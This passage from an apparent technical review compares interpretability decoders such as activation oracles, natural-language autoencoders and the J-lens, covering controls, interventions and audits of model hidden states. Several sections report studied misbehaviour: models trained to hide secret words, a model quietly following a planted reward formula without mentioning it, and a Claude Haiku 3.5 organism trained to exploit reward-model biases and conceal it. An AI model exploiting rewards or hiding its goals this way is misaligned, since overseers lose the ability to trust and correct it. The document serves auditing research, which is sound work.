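Averaging removes the rare words that make a turn easy to recognize, which leaves more room for the general characteristics that score well on the coverage test. The 87.9% win rate also includes wins over two weak versions of another design. Against per-token features ranked by highest strength, the averaged features won 79.7% of the time. Anthropic's summary gives a similar figure, 77%. The averaged features also came first on a text-similarity measure that did not use a language model as a judge.

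Even on documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times the length of an average training turn, the averaged features still identified topics that the per-token lists missed. However, an average can't show when in a turn the model reached a conclusion.

Averaging would let NLAs process long transcripts with far less computation, since they would need one description per turn instead of one per token. But existing decoders may not be able to read an averaged state. Der and colleagues measured how well each autoencoder reconstructs its input, on a scale where 0 is perfect and an output of all zeros scores 1. The per-token autoencoder scored 0.162 on single states but 0.355 on averages. The autoencoder for averaged states scored 0.097 on averages but 1.799 on single states, which is worse than returning zeros. An NLA or oracle trained on single states might fail in the same way, so it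 would probably need training on averages first.

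## Control experiments: how much of the pattern comes from the decoder

A decoder can fail on a hidden state that contains the answer, perhaps because it can't read states from that layer. It can also give the right answer when the state doesn't contain it, since it may infer the answer from the source text or from what it learned in pre-training. Control experiments try to distinguish these cases by keeping the hidden states the same and changing how a state enters the decoder, how the decoder was trained, or what counts as a success.

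### How the state enters the decoder

| Decoder | Where the state goes in | What it does to the placeholder's vector | Length of the inserted state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact extraction by Ghandeharioun and colleagues | every layer in turn | replaces it | unchanged |
| Oracles for open models | after the second layer | adds to it | same as the placeholder's vector |
| Oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 | layer 0 | replaces it | constant |
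| NLAs | token embedding | replaces it | constant |

For a placeholder vector h and a hidden state v, the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues built for open models compute

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The bars denote length, so the added vector is always as long as h. If the two vectors are at right angles, each contributes half of the squared length of the sum. Much of the placeholder therefore remains, as it does in placeholder contamination, but an oracle can learn to ignore it during training.

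Doubling the added vector raises its share to four fifths. When Bauer and colleagues increased the insertion strength, the overall AObench score rose only slightly, but the score for avoiding invented details rose from 79% to 85%. They suggest that one token rarely determines a language model's whole answer, and that a longer vector helps it do so.

Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing the placeholder's vector, as Pan's team did. During training, the vectors at that position grew 20 times longer with insertion after the first layer, and 100,000 times longer with insertion after the second. Adding to the placeholder's vector instead of replacing it solved the problem. In Llama-3.3-70B, inserting after the second layer rather than the first also reduced the training loss by about 10%, in line with the better task scores. Karvonen and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights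 in these oracles, and thought such weights might integrate a state more easily a little further from the embeddings.

For an NLA, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale the state to a fixed length α and insert it in place of a token embedding. In the open models, α is much larger than the length of a typical embedding. They suspect that this helps the state pass through the early layers with little change. For example, a vector of length 10 added by those layers would overwhelm a state of length 1 but hardly alter one of length 100.

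α was chosen by training the describer once on correct pairs of states and summaries and once on randomized pairs, then picking the value with the largest gap in final loss. If the describer got no information from the states, both versions would end with about the same loss. The describer is sensitive to α, so an NLA for one layer could do worse than an NLA for another only because its α was chosen less well. Both ways of scaling also discard the state's original length, so neither an oracle nor an NLA can use any information the model stores in it.

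Bauer and colleagues tried NLA-style insertion in oracles for Qwen3-8B, and every run did much worse than with the formula above, though they did not test this formally. They attribute this to token embeddings pointing in very different directions from later residual stream vectors, while vectors from the first layer onwards stay fairly similar from layer to layer. But replacement at layer 0 worked well in the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5. Karvonen and colleagues trained all of that oracle's weights, which may have let it adapt to the unusual input.

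### How a mismatch can look like missing content

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also inserted states from a smaller model into a larger one of the same family, using a learned affine map between their layers, and tried to recover the next token. The results were better when the source and insertion layers were at matching depths, and best when the insertion layer was early in the larger model.

If decoding works best when the source and insertion layers are at similar depths, varying only the source layer can produce a misleading peak. For example, if a researcher always inserts states a quarter of the way through the decoder, states from about a quarter of the way through the source model would do best, even if states from halfway through held just as much information. Repeating the sweep with another insertion layer can test for this. If the peak moves with the insertion layer, it probably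 reflects how well the two layers match, but if it stays in place, it is better evidence about the information in the states.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a severe mismatch in their work on NLAs. An untrained copy of the inspected model wrote nonsense when it received a hidden state as a token embedding, but after fine-tuning on summaries, it wrote coherent descriptions from the same kind of state. Someone who tried only the untrained copy could have concluded that the layer held nothing that words can express.

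Using one model to read another's states gives similarly inconsistent results. Li and colleagues trained a LatentQA decoder built on Ministral to answer questions from Llama 3.1 8B's states at layer 15. It was right 8% of the time on average, against 64% for a decoder built on Llama. But Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, used an adapter that converts each state into 64 input vectors. Their decoder, built on the small model Qwen3-4B, read Llama's states slightly better than one built on Llama. The tasks were different, but the Ministral result clearly doesn't show that other models can't read Llama's states.

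Zhao and colleagues developed a decoder that reconstructs the source text from the state at the text's last token. A separate model then answers questions using only the reconstruction. They compared the decoder with earlier methods on texts of up to 64 tokens, asking one question about the gist of each text and one about a detail. For each method, they chose the best layer on one set of texts and measured the score on another. In the table, 1 is a perfect score and every decoder is built on the model it reads.

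| Decoder | Best layer in Llama-3.1-8B (of 32) | Score | Best layer in Mistral Small 24B (of 40) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 21 | 0.03 | 4 | 0.02 |
| SelfIE | 27 | 0.12 | 19 | 0.04 |
| Activation oracle | 27 | 0.42 | 19 | 0.50 |
| LatentQA decoder | 27 | 0.48 | 39 | 0.52 |
| Zhao and colleagues, before preference training | 31 | 0.46 | 39 | 0.47 |
| Zhao and colleagues, after preference training | 31 | 0.61 | 39 | 0.59 |

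The untrained decoders scored close to zero in Mistral, so their best layers mean little. But the activation oracle and the LatentQA decoder scored about the same as each other in Mistral, and one did best near the middle layer while the other did best at or next to the last. A study that used only one of them could easily have reported the wrong depth for where information about the text peaks.

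The last two rows use states from the same layers, so the improvement must come from the decoder. Preference training rewarded reconstructions that let another model answer questions about the original text. The best results for this method came from very late layers, which is further evidence that late states hold more than the next token.

### Text inversion and text-only baselines

A decoder that recovers "Lisbon" from a hidden state can infer on its own that someone buying a flat there paid in euros. A text-only baseline tests whether recovering the input text (text inversion) could be enough to solve a task.

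Li and colleagues found that a text-only baseline beat patching on all six relations they tested. They also tested a trained LatentQA decoder, which receives the states of all the tokens, and averaged its results over source layers 1 to 15. With Llama, the decoder and the baseline were both right 64% of the time. With Ministral, the decoder was right 61% of the time and the baseline 68%. The decoder did significantly better than the baseline on athletes' positions and sports in Llama, but significantly worse on the countries that foods come from.

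They then tested whether the hidden states contain enough of the text to reconstruct it, a process called inversion. They trained separate models on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its hidden states, and gave Llama only the reconstruction and the question. For single states, the table shows results from the reconstruction model built on T5-Base, a small older language model. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

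| Relation | Patching, one state | Text reconstructed from one state | LatentQA decoder, all states | Text reconstructed from all states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to currency | 31 | 44 | 79 | 82 |
| Food to country of origin | 21 | 25 | 45 | 59 |
| Athlete to position | 41 | 21 | 66 | 58 |
| Athlete to sport | 73 | 49 | 84 | 76 |
| Product to company | 32 | 39 | 67 | 68 |
| Star to constellation | 28 | 5 | 41 | 42 |

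With all the states, the reconstructed text did about as well as the LatentQA decoder on average. With one state, it matched or beat patching on three relations but did much worse on athletes and stars. The reconstruction model may have had trouble spelling uncommon names. Patching also had an advantage in scoring because a correct answer at any insertion layer counted.

These results show that text inversion could explain the decoder's success on most of the relations. They don't show that the decoder works this way, since a state may contain both the text and the inspected model's own answer. To tell which of these the decoder uses, researchers need questions that it can't answer from the text or its own knowledge.

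Li and colleagues designed PersonaQA for this purpose, and Karvonen and colleagues built their own version in response to the objection. They fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, with attributes such as country and favorite food shuffled so that they can't be guessed from the name. The source prompt contains only the name. The oracle was trained on the original model, so its training data did not include the biographies.

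Untrained decoders answered about 5% of the open-ended questions correctly, and the fully trained oracles for open models about 14%. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Text inversion can't explain this improvement, so the oracles must recover some of what fine-tuning added. The low scores are harder to interpret because, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest, the facts may not be robustly represented in the states. The fine-tuned open models themselves answered more than 80% of the open-ended questions correctly, but only about 55% of equivalent yes/no questions. The model may also not retrieve a favorite food when the prompt only gives a name.

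The secret-keeping models provide another test that should not be solvable from the prompt's text alone. On two of the three tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best method that only prompts the model. In a separate small test, an oracle tried to detect factual errors in Qwen3-8B's description of a film. It found two of the three known errors and flagged one other statement, but asking Qwen about its statements worked about as well. Karvonen and colleagues therefore decided not to pursue error detection as a main test.

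Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five of their tests of NLA descriptions. They use the tests to compare NLAs with one another, not to show that an NLA is needed. They also argue that a describer can't copy the whole input, because its descriptions are under 500 tokens and the training texts can be longer. But descriptions sometimes quote the input, and a describer may need only the topic to make a good guess about the rest.

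Zhao and colleagues instead reconstruct the text from the activations, then have a model answer the question from that reconstruction. If the answer is wrong, a researcher can check whether the error was already in the reconstructed text or came from the model that answered. The method can't show what the inspected model inferred beyond the text, and the decoder may still be the cause of a poor reconstruction. The scores also call for some caution, because the model that judged the answers had supplied the rewards during training. After preference training, 28% of the reconstructions for Llama and 56% of those for Mistral were highly repetitive, compared with less than 1% before.

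### What the decoder adds

A decoder's own knowledge can make its output misleading even when it doesn't reconstruct the text. If the source text describes a blue banana and the decoder recovers "banana" from the state but not "blue", it may describe the fruit as yellow. Li and colleagues found this kind of substitution when the decoder had learned facts that the inspected model had not. The decoder answered from its own knowledge, so its output was weak evidence of what the inspected model had learned.

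Questions can also lead to fabricated answers. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, the oracle's output was a fabricated and unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Simple rewording of a question changed their oracles' scores by up to 10%.

NLA descriptions are not answers to questions, but they also contain many false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 against the source texts. About 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or other entities and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. The false claims were usually still related to the text. During training, the reconstruction of the hidden states improved, but the overall rate of false claims stayed roughly constant.

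A description that allows better reconstruction is not necessarily more accurate, because a false claim can also help the reconstructor. If the description names the wrong king from the right dynasty, it still gives the reconstructor the correct dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. The differences were too noisy to reliably identify individual false claims.

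Another control experiment tested whether the descriptions contained a hidden code that only the reconstructor could read. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. Replacing the descriptions with short summaries reduced the FVE much more, but summaries also leave out information.

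In a test on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the FVE was a poor measure of accuracy. One NLA started from ordinary summaries and another from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. After training, their FVEs were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68, but only 7.6% of the first NLA's claims were plausible, compared with 0.7% of the second's. In another run, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence about Carthage to every starting summary. Training did remove that sentence, probably because it took up space without helping reconstruction. If the same holds for larger models, a higher FVE at one layer doesn't show that the descriptions of that layer are more accurate.

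For oracles, Bauer and colleagues recommend sampling several answers and keeping only those that mostly agree. On Taboo, an oracle named the secret word 46.6% of the time from a single state. When they required at least 80% agreement among ten samples, it answered only 19.4% of the questions but got 94.3% of those right. This removes many unstable guesses but can't detect a mistake the decoder makes every time.

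### What the decoder leaves out

Training can also stop an oracle from reporting information in the states. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained oracles on states from layer 18 of these copies. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model became worse at finding "leaf".

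The table gives results for models that were fine-tuned only on the secret-word game and that give hints about their word. Exact recovery means the oracle named the word, and semantic recovery also counts close associations.

| Oracle trained on | Exact recovery (%) | Semantic recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94 | 99 |
| A model with a different secret word | 71 | 86 |
| A model with the same secret word | 35 | 51 |

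The oracle trained on the original model nearly always found the word, so the states contained enough information to identify it. Linear probes could also detect the word inside the oracles that failed to say it. Bersia and Gaintseva also removed parts of the oracles' training in different layers. They conclude from the probe results and these removals that the failure arises in the oracle's middle to late layers, where it turns what it has read into an answer.

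One possible reason is that the word influenced every training state but did not help answer the training questions, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The effect was much smaller for models trained to refuse to discuss their word, though all the oracles performed worse on these models. The experiment used only one source layer, but the same problem could distort a comparison of layers. If an oracle learns to ignore a concept mainly in states from one depth, the concept will seem to be missing at that depth.

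### Counting a success at any layer

When a decoder tries many layers and needs to succeed only once, luck can produce an impressive score. Suppose each layer has a 2% chance of giving the right answer by accident. With 40 independent layers, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

More than half of the items would then count as successes even if the states contained nothing relevant. Real layers are not independent, because neighboring states are similar. If 40 layers behaved like five independent ones, about 10% of the items would count as successes.

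In the fact-extraction experiment of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, patching had 28 attempts at each source layer, one for each insertion layer in GPT-J, while the linear probe had only one. This advantage matters most when there are few possible answers. A decoder asked whether a substance is a solid, liquid or gas could easily mention the right one by accident in one of 28 outputs, so the 92% success rate on that relation may be inflated. It is much less likely to name a company's chief executive by accident, so the 48% success rate on that relation is more convincing.

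Ghandeharioun and colleagues used an even more generous rule in an experiment on two-step questions, such as who runs the company that created Visual Basic Script. They took the state at the end of the phrase describing the company and inserted it into the rest of the question. They counted a question as answered if any combination of source and insertion layer succeeded, and Vicuna 13B's 40 layers allow 1,600 combinations. The model answered 50% of 46 questions correctly with patching, compared with about 20% when answering normally and 36% when prompted to think step by step. They describe this as a proof of concept rather than a competitor to step-by-step reasoning, and acknowledge that they used their knowledge of how the questions were built.

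In their main patching results, Li and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if patching succeeded at any insertion layer, as the original method does. When they used only source layer 15 and inserted the state at the first layer, average accuracy with Llama fell from 38% to 12%. Some of this drop may come from a mismatch between the two layers. Missing information at layer 15 is a less likely cause, because the LatentQA decoder, which gives one output per question, did almost as well with states from layer 15 as on average over layers 1 to 15.

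Gong and colleagues' success rates for Concept Lens also count a success at any layer in the workspace band. Kaplan and colleagues give separate success rates for the best layers and for any layer, which is more useful. Some of the difference between the two rates may be real, because different words can become readable at different layers.

To estimate how much luck contributes, a researcher could insert states from unrelated prompts, using the same layers and scoring rule, and compare the success rate with that for the original states. In a related check, Bersia and Gaintseva ranked the secret word in a logit-lens readout and compared its rank with results for shuffled labels. Some of the readouts from models that refuse to discuss their secret word were close to this baseline. AObench also corrects for chance.

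The same problem arises when researchers search many token positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues classified a transcript as showing test awareness if the NLA's description of at least one of 50 random tokens indicated it. If each description had an independent 1% chance of being a false alarm, this rule would flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts. In practice, it flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers use this 4% as an approximate noise level for judging the results on real tests.

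### Accuracy and ROC AUC

Poor scoring can also hide information that a decoder finds. On the sycophancy test where the original Qwen oracle's accuracy was only 0.50, its ROC AUC was 0.83. ROC AUC is the probability that a sycophantic example gets a higher score than a non-sycophantic one, where the score is how strongly the oracle favors "Yes" over "No". Bauer and colleagues gave this result in reply to an earlier report that oracles detected sycophancy little better than chance.

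Suppose two sycophantic answers score −1 and −2, and two other answers score −3 and −4. The oracle outputs "No" whenever the score is below zero, so it gets two of the four right, an accuracy of 0.5. Its AUC is 1 because both sycophantic answers score higher than both of the others. Suppose that states from another layer raise every score by 2.5. Accuracy rises to 1 and the AUC stays the same. A plot of accuracy would make the second layer look more informative about sycophancy, although the oracle separates the answers equally well at both layers.

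Bauer and colleagues recommend the AUC for yes/no questions, partly because it depends less on the wording of the question. But using the AUC doesn't make the oracle's individual answers more useful. An auditor who asks about a single state will still usually get "No" unless someone has used labeled examples to find a better threshold for that layer.

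## Interventions: whether the decoded content matters at that layer and token

Even a correct description of a hidden state may concern information the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers edit the decoded text, turn the original and edited versions back into vectors, and add the difference between them to the hidden state at the layer and token they decoded. They then let the model continue from the altered state and check whether its behavior changes to match the edit.

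If the intervention changes the model's behavior as predicted, and a random vector of the same length has less effect, the model responds to that direction at that layer and token. But it may not have relied on the decoded content in its normal run. For example, a vector built from a text about mice might make the word "mouse" more likely regardless of what the model would otherwise have written. Researchers also need to test other layers and tokens to learn whether the effect is specific to the ones they chose.

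A failed edit is harder to interpret. The model may not use the content at all, or may use it at a different layer. Other tokens may hold copies that the edit doesn't change, or the edited vector may be inaccurate or too weak.

### Changing a planned rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the rabbit couplet with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break after "grab it", the NLA's description referred to a rabbit as the likely ending. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. The NLA's reconstructor then converted the two versions into vectors ĥ_orig and ĥ_edit. With Δ = ĥ_edit − ĥ_orig, they changed the hidden state h at the line break to

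h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the length of the added vector relative to that of the state. At α = 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a success rate of roughly 50%. Even at strengths that eliminated "rabbit", fewer than 80% of the completions ended in "mouse" or "house", because some of the text became partly incoherent, as in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". A vector half as long as the state is a large change, so some damage is unsurprising. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be imperfect.

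The edit worked even though the NLA's description contained invented details, such as the heading "Foolish poetry!". The heading appeared in both versions, so subtracting one vector from the other should cancel most of its effect.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced the state with ĥ_edit, scaled to the original length, instead of adding a difference. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" when they used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

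Replacement is a harder test than adding the difference because it discards everything the reconstructor fails to recover. Suppose the first number in a two-dimensional state represents the rhyme and the second represents the rest of the poem. The original state is (3, 4), but the reconstructor returns (3, 1) for the original description and (−3, 1) for the edited one. Ignoring the scaling, adding the difference between the two reconstructions to the original state gives (−3, 4), which changes the rhyme and keeps the rest. Replacement gives (−3, 1), which also loses most of the information about the rest of the poem.

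The difference between the Haiku and Opus results is consistent with the layer mattering, but the two experiments also differed in model and NLA. Training NLAs at several layers of Opus and repeating the replacement with each would be a better test.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the J-lens to give another example of rhyme planning, in a couplet whose first line ends in "night". At the start of the second line, the lens yields "fight", and the model then writes "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the "fight" direction for the "light" direction, the line ended in "morning light" instead.

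The change from "coming" to "morning" suggests that the edit did more than make the model more likely to write "light", since that alone probably wouldn't change an earlier word to fit it. But this is one example, and the researchers made the exchange at every token position, so it doesn't show that the plan is stored at the line break.

### Changing a reward to a penalty

In another experiment on Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made an edit that did not name the expected output. The user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions mentioned both the reward and a suspicion that the request might be a test.

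The researchers found that the closing angle bracket of the tag around the formula strongly encoded the reward. They replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions of that token, averaged the difference vectors from five descriptions, and added the result at that one token. They repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions.

The model gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number. Since the edit did not mention odd numbers, the vector probably did not work just by promoting particular words. This supports the claim that the state at the bracket holds information about the reward, and that the model uses this information to choose a number.

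Small changes to the prompt, including the size of the reward, affected how often the model gave even numbers, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API. A random vector is also a fairly weak control, because most random directions have little meaning in a model. A vector from an unrelated edit to the same description would be a stricter test of whether the change from "reward" to "penalty" was responsible.

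### Swapping a concept the model does not state

With the J-lens, researchers can edit a state without generating a description first. Each token has a direction at each layer, so they can exchange one concept for another and leave the rest of the state unchanged. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant", and let c hold the strengths of those directions in the state. Gurnee and colleagues compute

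h′ = h + V · (σ(c) − c)

where σ swaps the two strengths. If "spider" has a strength of 3 and "ant" has a strength of 0.5, they become 0.5 and 3.

When the prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model must first identify a spider. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the model's activations changed its answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept for a random one from the same category ranked the matching answer first in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded less often in all three models.

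The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer, 8, in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. To check, Gurnee and colleagues swapped intermediate concepts and answers over different ranges of layers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. The model therefore seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer.

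When Opus 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens readouts of the three results separate around layer 71 on the 0–100 scale. The result 21 reaches the top first, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the last layers. Patching experiments confirmed that these results affect the computation at the depths where they appear in the readouts.

Some concepts were much harder to swap. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a single swap of a country, month, animal or number would change the answers to several different questions. For example, swapping France for China should change the capital, the language and the continent. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, but number swaps failed in all 48. Over all four categories, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

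Failures were most common where the original concept appeared only weakly in the J-lens readout. The number results may mean that the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, the part of each state that a few J-lens directions can represent, or that it represents them along directions that don't match the lens's directions for number words. The intervention would then edit the wrong part of the state, even though the model was using the number.

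Gurnee and colleagues tested how much of a concept's effect depends on the J-space. They built directions for intermediate concepts without using the lens, by averaging the states from prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. They then split each direction into a J-space part, which typically held 10 to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. On 90 two-step questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but kept the J-space strengths fixed at their original values, the answer changed in only 6% of trials. The remainder therefore seems to work mostly by causing later layers to put the concept back into the J-space.

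### Concept Lens swaps in five open models

Gong and colleagues extended these swaps to concepts that span several tokens. They paired prompts about the same relation but with different unstated concepts. In one prompt's state, they replaced the direction of the original concept with that of the other prompt's concept, then checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They set the strength of the added direction by measuring the concept in the other prompt's state, not by tuning it to the results.

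The table gives percentages from 2,400 trials per model, using Concept Lens built on the J-lens. A clean swap means the new answer entered the model's top ten and the original answer left it.

| Model | New answer in top ten, full swap | Clean swap, full swap | Clean swap, adding only | Clean swap, removing only | Clean swap, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.5 | 38.2 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
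| Gemma-3-12B | 48.0 | 44.2 | 31.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.6 | 41.9 | 24.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.6 | 15.7 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.2 | 59.0 | 54.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Adding the new concept produced most of the effect, particularly in Llama-3.3-70B. Removing the old concept often pushed the original answer out of the top ten but rarely brought in the new one, as we would expect if the model then lacked the information it needed. The random directions had little effect, so the size of the change can't explain the result.

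Template Lens achieved clean swaps in only 1.4 to 9.8% of trials. This is surprising because in Claude, swapping the Tchaikovsky and Beethoven directions changed the nationality the model gave for a composer from Russian to German, and the success rate did not fall for longer names. The models and the way each team built the directions could both contribute to the difference.

A decoder can be much better at finding a concept without being much better at changing it. Replacing the J-lens with the R-lens improved Concept Lens's readouts by at least 15 percentage points but changed the clean-swap rate by between −2.2 and +5.6 points. The swap experiments supplied the right concepts in advance, so the R-lens's better concept suggestions could not improve the results.

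These success rates can't be compared directly with those for Claude, where the new answer had to rank first. Gong and colleagues also chose the intervention layers before the test, so the results don't show which depth works best.

### Moving an intermediate result to another layer

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used patching to help Vicuna 13B answer two-step questions, such as who runs the company behind a product. They moved the state that should contain the intermediate concept to another layer and into the rest of the question, rather than replacing the concept.

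The improvement may occur because the model identifies the company too late for the layers that would normally retrieve its chief executive. Inserting the state at an earlier layer would then let those layers use it. However, the experiment counted a success if any pair of layers worked, so it gives little evidence about the layer at which the model completes each step.

### Readable content that the model does not use

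Gurnee and colleagues also found cases where the lens decoded a concept correctly but changing that concept had no effect on the task. They gave the model passages in a language that the text did not name, such as Spanish, and replaced that language's direction with the direction for another language, such as French, across the question tokens.

When asked to name the language, the model answered "French" instead of "Spanish". When asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the J-lens readouts about equally often in all these tasks, so the readouts alone could not have shown which tasks depended on that content.

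A task about line lengths gave a similar result. When the model was asked how many characters a line contained, swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. When the model continued the text, the same swap did not affect where it broke the line. The lens found almost no numbers during the continuation, yet the model broke the lines at about the right length, so it must have used some representation of length that the lens missed.

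The broader ablation of the ten strongest J-lens directions, which nearly eliminated correct answers to two-step questions, supports the same conclusion. Gurnee and colleagues did not ablate the directions for words the model was already likely to produce next. Sonnet 4.5 still did almost as well at judging whether sentences were grammatical, extracting answers from a text and finding the odd one out. On translation, summarization, analogies and writing sonnets, it fell well below the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on math problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning, probably because it could read intermediate results from the text instead of holding them in its hidden states.

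This ablation had light, medium and heavy versions, which covered different ranges of layers. Comparing them doesn't show which layers are responsible for two-step reasoning, because changing the range also changes how much of the computation the ablation disturbs.

### One concept with different roles at different depths

In a smaller experiment, Gurnee and colleagues compared two ranges of layers. Each prompt implied something without naming it. For example, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implies France. The model then had to name either that country or a different one. In each case, the researchers removed the "France" direction from either layers 38–54 or layers 75–92.

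| Layers without the concept's direction | Effect when the model should name the concept | Effect when the model should avoid the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 38–54 | little change | names it about five times as often |
| 75–92 | names it less often | names it even less often |

Removing the late direction made the word less likely under both instructions, so this direction seems to push the model towards saying the word. The early direction seems to help the model work out which word to avoid, a role that a researcher would miss by testing only the late layers.

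The experiment used 63 prompts on which the model had originally done well at both tasks. Almost any disturbance could make results on prompts selected this way look worse, so the researchers also removed the direction of another concept from the same category. This increased avoidance errors much less, which suggests that the effect depends on which concept is removed.

### Reporting an injected concept

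Researchers can also inject a concept unrelated to the prompt and ask the model what it detects. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, Lindsey found that models can sometimes report such concepts. Gurnee and colleagues adapted his method for the J-lens by telling the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations.

Before injecting anything, the researchers started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", which was also among the top J-lens readouts at a comma in the user's message. They then injected a J-lens direction, such as the one for "lightning", across the user's message, and the model reported the injected concept in most trials. It did not write "lightning" earlier in its answer, so the injection didn't simply make the word more likely everywhere.

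The strength of the injection and the kind of direction both affected how highly the model ranked the concept. When Gurnee and colleagues split ordinary concept vectors into a J-space part and a remainder, the J-space part was almost as effective as a pure J-lens direction. The remainder produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues also gives some indirect evidence about depth. They identified the 1% of attention heads in the workspace band that best copied J-lens content between tokens, and found them concentrated in the first half of the band. Disabling these heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. If the model depends on these heads to carry the concept from the user's message to its answer, an injection above their layers should be much harder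 to report.

To test this prediction, researchers would need to inject the same concepts at each layer over a range of strengths. A single strength could favor some layers, because adding the same vector changes an activation with a small norm proportionally more than one with a large norm. Gong and colleagues cite 2026 papers by Lindsey and by Singh and colleagues as evidence that introspection results are sensitive to the prompt and the injection settings. A failure to report a concept at one layer could therefore be due to the settings rather than a limit on what the model can detect there.

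## Audits of single models: another layer or token, another finding

The clearest case of an audit whose result depended on the layer involves a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers deliberately gave a hidden goal to see whether auditors could find it. NLAs trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the goal, but those trained on a layer two thirds of the way through revealed only some of the odd behaviors the goal caused.

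### A hidden goal in Claude Haiku 3.5

During reinforcement learning, a reward model trained to imitate human judgments often scores a chatbot's answers. These scores can be systematically wrong, and researchers trained the organism to exploit such errors. They first trained it on synthetic documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. According to the paper, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They then trained the organism to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

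Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA for the organism on ordinary text that excluded the synthetic documents. They chose the layer just before the midpoint because Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found a feature for reward-model bias there. They then decoded the marker that opens the assistant's turn in nine prompts, which ranged from "What is your hidden goal?" to a request for an omelette recipe. As training went on, the descriptions generally mentioned exploiting reward models more often, and some named the Oxford study. The number of mentions is a noisy measure, because it also spiked about halfway through training for reasons the researchers do not understand.

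The NLAs for the later layer never mentioned reward models, although they often mentioned the organism's individual biases. An auditor who used only these NLAs could have reported a bias toward chocolate in recipes without learning what connected it to the model's other biases.

The NLAs for the later layers might have been worse, but earlier work with sparse autoencoders makes this less likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Lindsey and colleagues also found no features for reward-model bias in those layers. Perhaps the model uses the general concept to determine which bias applies, and the later layers mostly represent the result. Removing the concept at the earlier layer and checking whether the chocolate disappears would test this.

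The type of decoder also mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on ordinary text at the same layer, just before the midpoint. In the audits, the autoencoder yielded features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the general concept. A researcher who saw only this result could have concluded that the layer did not represent the concept. Bricken and colleagues had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder only when its training data included the synthetic documents.

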